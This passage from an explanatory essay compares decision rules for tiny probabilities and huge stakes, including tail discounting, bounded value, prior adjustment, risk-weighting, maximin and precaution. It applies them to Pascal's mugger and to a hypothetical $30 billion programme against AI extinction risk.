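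Tail discounting has strange results close to the threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one good life with a probability just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that precise rules for ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, either lead to fanatical choices of their own or produce circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context does not help.

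Tail discounting also does much less to defeat longtermist arguments than one might expect. If extinction has a 1% probability and a donation lowers it by a trillionth of a percentage point, the probability is far above the threshold both before and after, so the reduction counts in full. If there is also a 1% chance that humanity will have 10⁵² descendants, those lives count too. To exclude the donation, one has to ignore small chances of making a difference, which raises the problem of voting again.

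*Expected Value Fanaticism* includes another option, knowledge-based discounting, which means roughly ignoring whatever one knows will not happen. This would distinguish the mugger's claim from AI risk quite well. Most people would say they know the mugger has no magical powers, but few could claim to know that AI will not cause extinction. However, it is hard to explain why someone can know that a mugger is lying but cannot know that their lottery ticket will lose.

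### Limiting how much an outcome can matter

If value has an upper limit, the mugger can't always make up for a lower chance of keeping his promise by promising to save more lives. Suppose saving N lives is worth N × K ÷ (N + K), where K is a trillion. Saving the 8.3 billion people alive today is then worth 8.2 billion lives, almost the same as without the limit, but saving 10⁵² people is worth no more than a trillion. At $10 million per life, paying the mugger $5 is worthwhile only if he has at least a 1 in 2 quintillion chance of keeping his promise, however many lives he promises to save. The $30 billion programme would need to lower the risk by 1 in 330 million to break even, compared with 1 in 3 × 10⁴⁸ if all 10⁵² lives counted fully.

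Stopping Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens to kill people, requires a limit on how bad an outcome can be as well as on how good. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness especially implausible, since a further year of suffering does not seem to matter less just because there has already been so much of it.

An upper limit on value also causes problems. For example, you might have to choose between two bets on a coin toss. The first gives you 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is already close enough to the limit, you should choose the first bet, giving up a 50% chance of nearly 10⁸⁰ more happy years to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

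Beckstead and Thomas also point out that how close the world is to the limit can depend on events that nobody can now affect. If trillions of people lived wonderful lives in a distant galaxy long ago, ending poverty on Earth or saving humanity from extinction would add almost nothing to the total. One could avoid this by applying the limit only to the difference an action makes, but then people's choices might depend on whether they considered their actions separately or together.

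### Adjusting speculative estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in a 2011 essay that people should not take expected-value estimates literally, even when the estimates are unbiased. Someone who calculates that a charity is a thousand times better than the rest has usually made a mistake, because very few charities are that good. People should therefore combine the estimate with a prior, which is what they would have expected before seeing it, and give rougher estimates less weight.

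If the prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate X has a standard error of s, the adjusted estimate is

X ÷ (1 + s²).

If the error is as large as the estimate, an estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, 10 becomes 0.1, and 1,000 becomes 0.001. Past a certain point, the mugger's offer therefore loses value as he promises more.

This result depends on using a bell curve as the prior, which gives extremely good opportunities almost no probability. Saving a life costs hundreds of times less through some health programmes than through others, so a prior that allows for a few exceptional programmes is more realistic. With such a prior, large estimates shrink much less.

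The worked example's return of $113 per dollar also needs this adjustment. The table assumes that returns vary by factors rather than fixed amounts, and that a typical programme's return could differ from the prior by a factor of ten.

| Typical return on such programmes | The $113 could be wrong by a factor of 10 | By a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 per dollar | $11 | $2.60 |
| $0.10 per dollar | $3.40 | $0.41 |

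The programme fails only if the estimate is very rough and such programmes usually waste most of their money. A sceptic could reasonably believe both, given how little anyone knows about the effect of safety spending. This is a doubt about how well mitigation works, and someone who adjusts the estimate to reflect it can still maximise expected value with the adjusted figure.

### Risk aversion

Expected value weights each outcome in proportion to its probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks it can be rational to give the worst outcomes more weight than that. In her theory, the value of a gamble is the value of its worst outcome plus the possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of the improvement. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², so a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%.

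For someone who considers extinction the worst outcome, this makes mitigation more valuable. If survival is worth 1 and extinction 0, raising the chance of survival from 99% to 99.1% adds 0.991² − 0.99², or about 0.002, twice the 0.001 it adds in expected value. The $30 billion programme could then cost twice as much and still be worthwhile.

Pettigrew, another philosopher, shows that the same attitude can lead to the opposite conclusion. Humanity could survive into a long future of terrible suffering, which may be worse than extinction. Suppose a good future is worth 1, an equally bad one is worth −1, extinction is worth 0, and survival has a 70% chance of leading to the good future. The expected value of survival is 0.4. With r(p) = p², its value is −1 + 0.49 × 2 = −0.02, slightly worse than extinction. Pettigrew presents this as a problem for longtermists, not as a reason to cause extinction.

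The calculation leaves out the deaths of the 8.3 billion people alive today, which would outweigh it for anyone who gives the present reasonable weight. It also depends on the chance of a terrible future. With r(p) = p², survival is better than extinction if that chance is below about 29%. Someone who put it at 10% would value survival at 0.62 and still want to prevent extinction. Pettigrew's argument matters most because it makes improving the future more urgent for cautious people who think it could be terrible.

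Risk aversion of this kind does not stop the mugger. Beckstead and Thomas note that r(p) may be much smaller than p but is still greater than zero, so a large enough promise will make up for its small size. If r(p) = p² and the chance is 1 in 10 quadrillion, the mugger has to promise more than 10³² happy days instead of more than 10¹⁶, which he can do just as easily.

### Worst cases and precaution

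Some rules do without probabilities altogether. According to maximin, one should choose the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in a 2020 article, considers this a terrible idea for most regulation but attractive in four situations:

- the worst outcome is very bad and not improbable;
- it is highly improbable, but so bad that preventing it is worth the cost in expected value;
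- the probabilities have "fat tails", so that very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones;
- nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes at all.

In the first two situations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may support the same decision as maximin, so maximin adds little. The fourth may apply to advanced AI if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that estimates of its risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Sunstein warns that even then, maximin is hard to defend when removing the danger would be very expensive or mean giving up very large benefits.

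Strict maximin also gives poor guidance on the $30 billion programme. Extinction is possible with or without the programme, but the worst outcome with it is worse because the government has also spent $30 billion. Maximin therefore favours doing nothing, although it would support a ban that made extinction impossible, even if the ban had very large drawbacks. If humanity could also die out without AI, even a ban would leave the worst outcome unchanged.

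The precautionary principle is less rigid. It usually means that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges governments to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. They rely on the size of the possible harm and on general agreement that its probability is not zero.

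Agreeing that a probability is not zero is too weak a basis for policy, because the same reasoning would support the laser array against aliens. The precautionary principle also doesn't determine how much to spend. A government could satisfy it with a few million dollars for research or with a worldwide ban. Precaution can also be a reason against delaying AI, if delay would cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

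### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas show that no rule avoids strange consequences. In their example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, and he offers 100 years with a probability of 99.9% × 99.9%, then 1,000 years, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 exchanges, your ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

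Each exchange looks like a clear improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. The general argument has four steps.

1. Start with any certain reward.
2. Suppose that a large enough increase in the reward always makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
3. Repeat the exchange until the probability is as small as you like.
4. If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive (if C is better than B, and B is better than A, then C is better than A), the last gamble is better than the certain reward.

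Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts all four steps reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical. Someone who rejects the second step is timid, and must sometimes refuse to make an outcome arbitrarily better because doing so would make it slightly less likely. The only other option is to deny that "better than" is transitive. Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples. It would be timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shop, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because you might win the lottery tomorrow.

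A person with intransitive preferences might prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. They could pay a small fee to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, which would leave them with what they started with and willing to pay again. Theories that limit value or ignore probabilities below a threshold are timid, and have the problems with distant galaxies and sudden cut-offs described above.

Reckless theories have problems too. Someone who always prefers a large enough reward at a tiny probability must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to every finite one. Any chance that some religion or technology offers eternal life would outweigh all the ordinary good they could do. Beckstead and Thomas also find that even a little uncertainty about which theory is right can make a person reckless. If they use expected utility to choose between theories, a 1% chance that a reckless theory is true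 can determine what they do.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepted the reckless option in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022). He argues that people who reject fanaticism must refuse some very attractive exchanges, as in the devil's offers. They must also either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. He also argues that their choices can depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as how many people lived well in ancient Egypt.

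Wilkinson's last problem is that someone who rejects fanaticism might have to choose the safe option until they learned more about ancient history, even if they knew they would choose the long shot whatever they learned. It would be odd to wait for this information when every possible finding would lead them to the same choice.

Fanatics face a similar problem, however. Imagine two separate plays of Bernoulli's coin game, paid in happy days instead of dollars. A fanatic would give up any finite prize from the first play for the chance to play the second, because the expected prize from the second is infinite. Yet before either play, the two are equally good. So fanatics, too, sometimes know how they would choose if they learned more, but cannot make that choice now. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory, not just expected-value maximisation, has to give up at least one very plausible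 principle about when one gamble is better than another.

A different response is to reject the demand for a complete theory. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies to Beckstead and Thomas that people can use formal decision theory where it works and ignore it when values become huge, much as engineers use a formula only within the range where it is reliable. But people who do this have to say roughly where the theory stops working, or they could abandon it whenever they disliked the answer. The worked example is probably within the reliable range, since it uses a 1% risk, living people, and a standard value of life. A calculation with 10⁵² lives and a probability of 10⁻¹⁷ is much harder to trust.

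### How the rules apply to mitigation

The table compares the $30 billion programme with a project that lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁷ and is worth its cost only because of 10⁵² possible future lives.

| Rule | $30 billion programme | Project that depends on 10⁵² future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value with no limit | Passes | Passes |
| Ignoring improbable outcomes | Passes | Passes if such a future is likely enough |
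| Ignoring small chances of making a difference | Passes if the threshold is below 1 in 1,000 | Fails, on any of the thresholds above |
| A limit on value | Passes unless the limit is very low | Fails if the limit is low enough |
| Adjustment towards a prior | Usually passes | Usually fails |
| Risk-weighting, with extinction as the worst outcome | Passes more easily | Passes |
| Risk-weighting, with a terrible future as the worst outcome | May fail if present lives count for little | May fail |
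| Strict maximin | Fails | Fails |
| Precautionary principle | Supports action, but not a particular budget | Unclear |

Most of these rules therefore affect only the project with astronomical stakes. Risk-weighting can justify more mitigation than expected value does, and maximin can justify an extremely expensive ban, but only if the ban makes extinction impossible. Someone who wants to reject the $30 billion programme by choice of rule alone has few good options. They could ignore any chance of making a difference below, say, 1 in 500, but would then have to ignore most of the risks that the EPA regulates, which are usually no higher than 1 in 1,000 per year.
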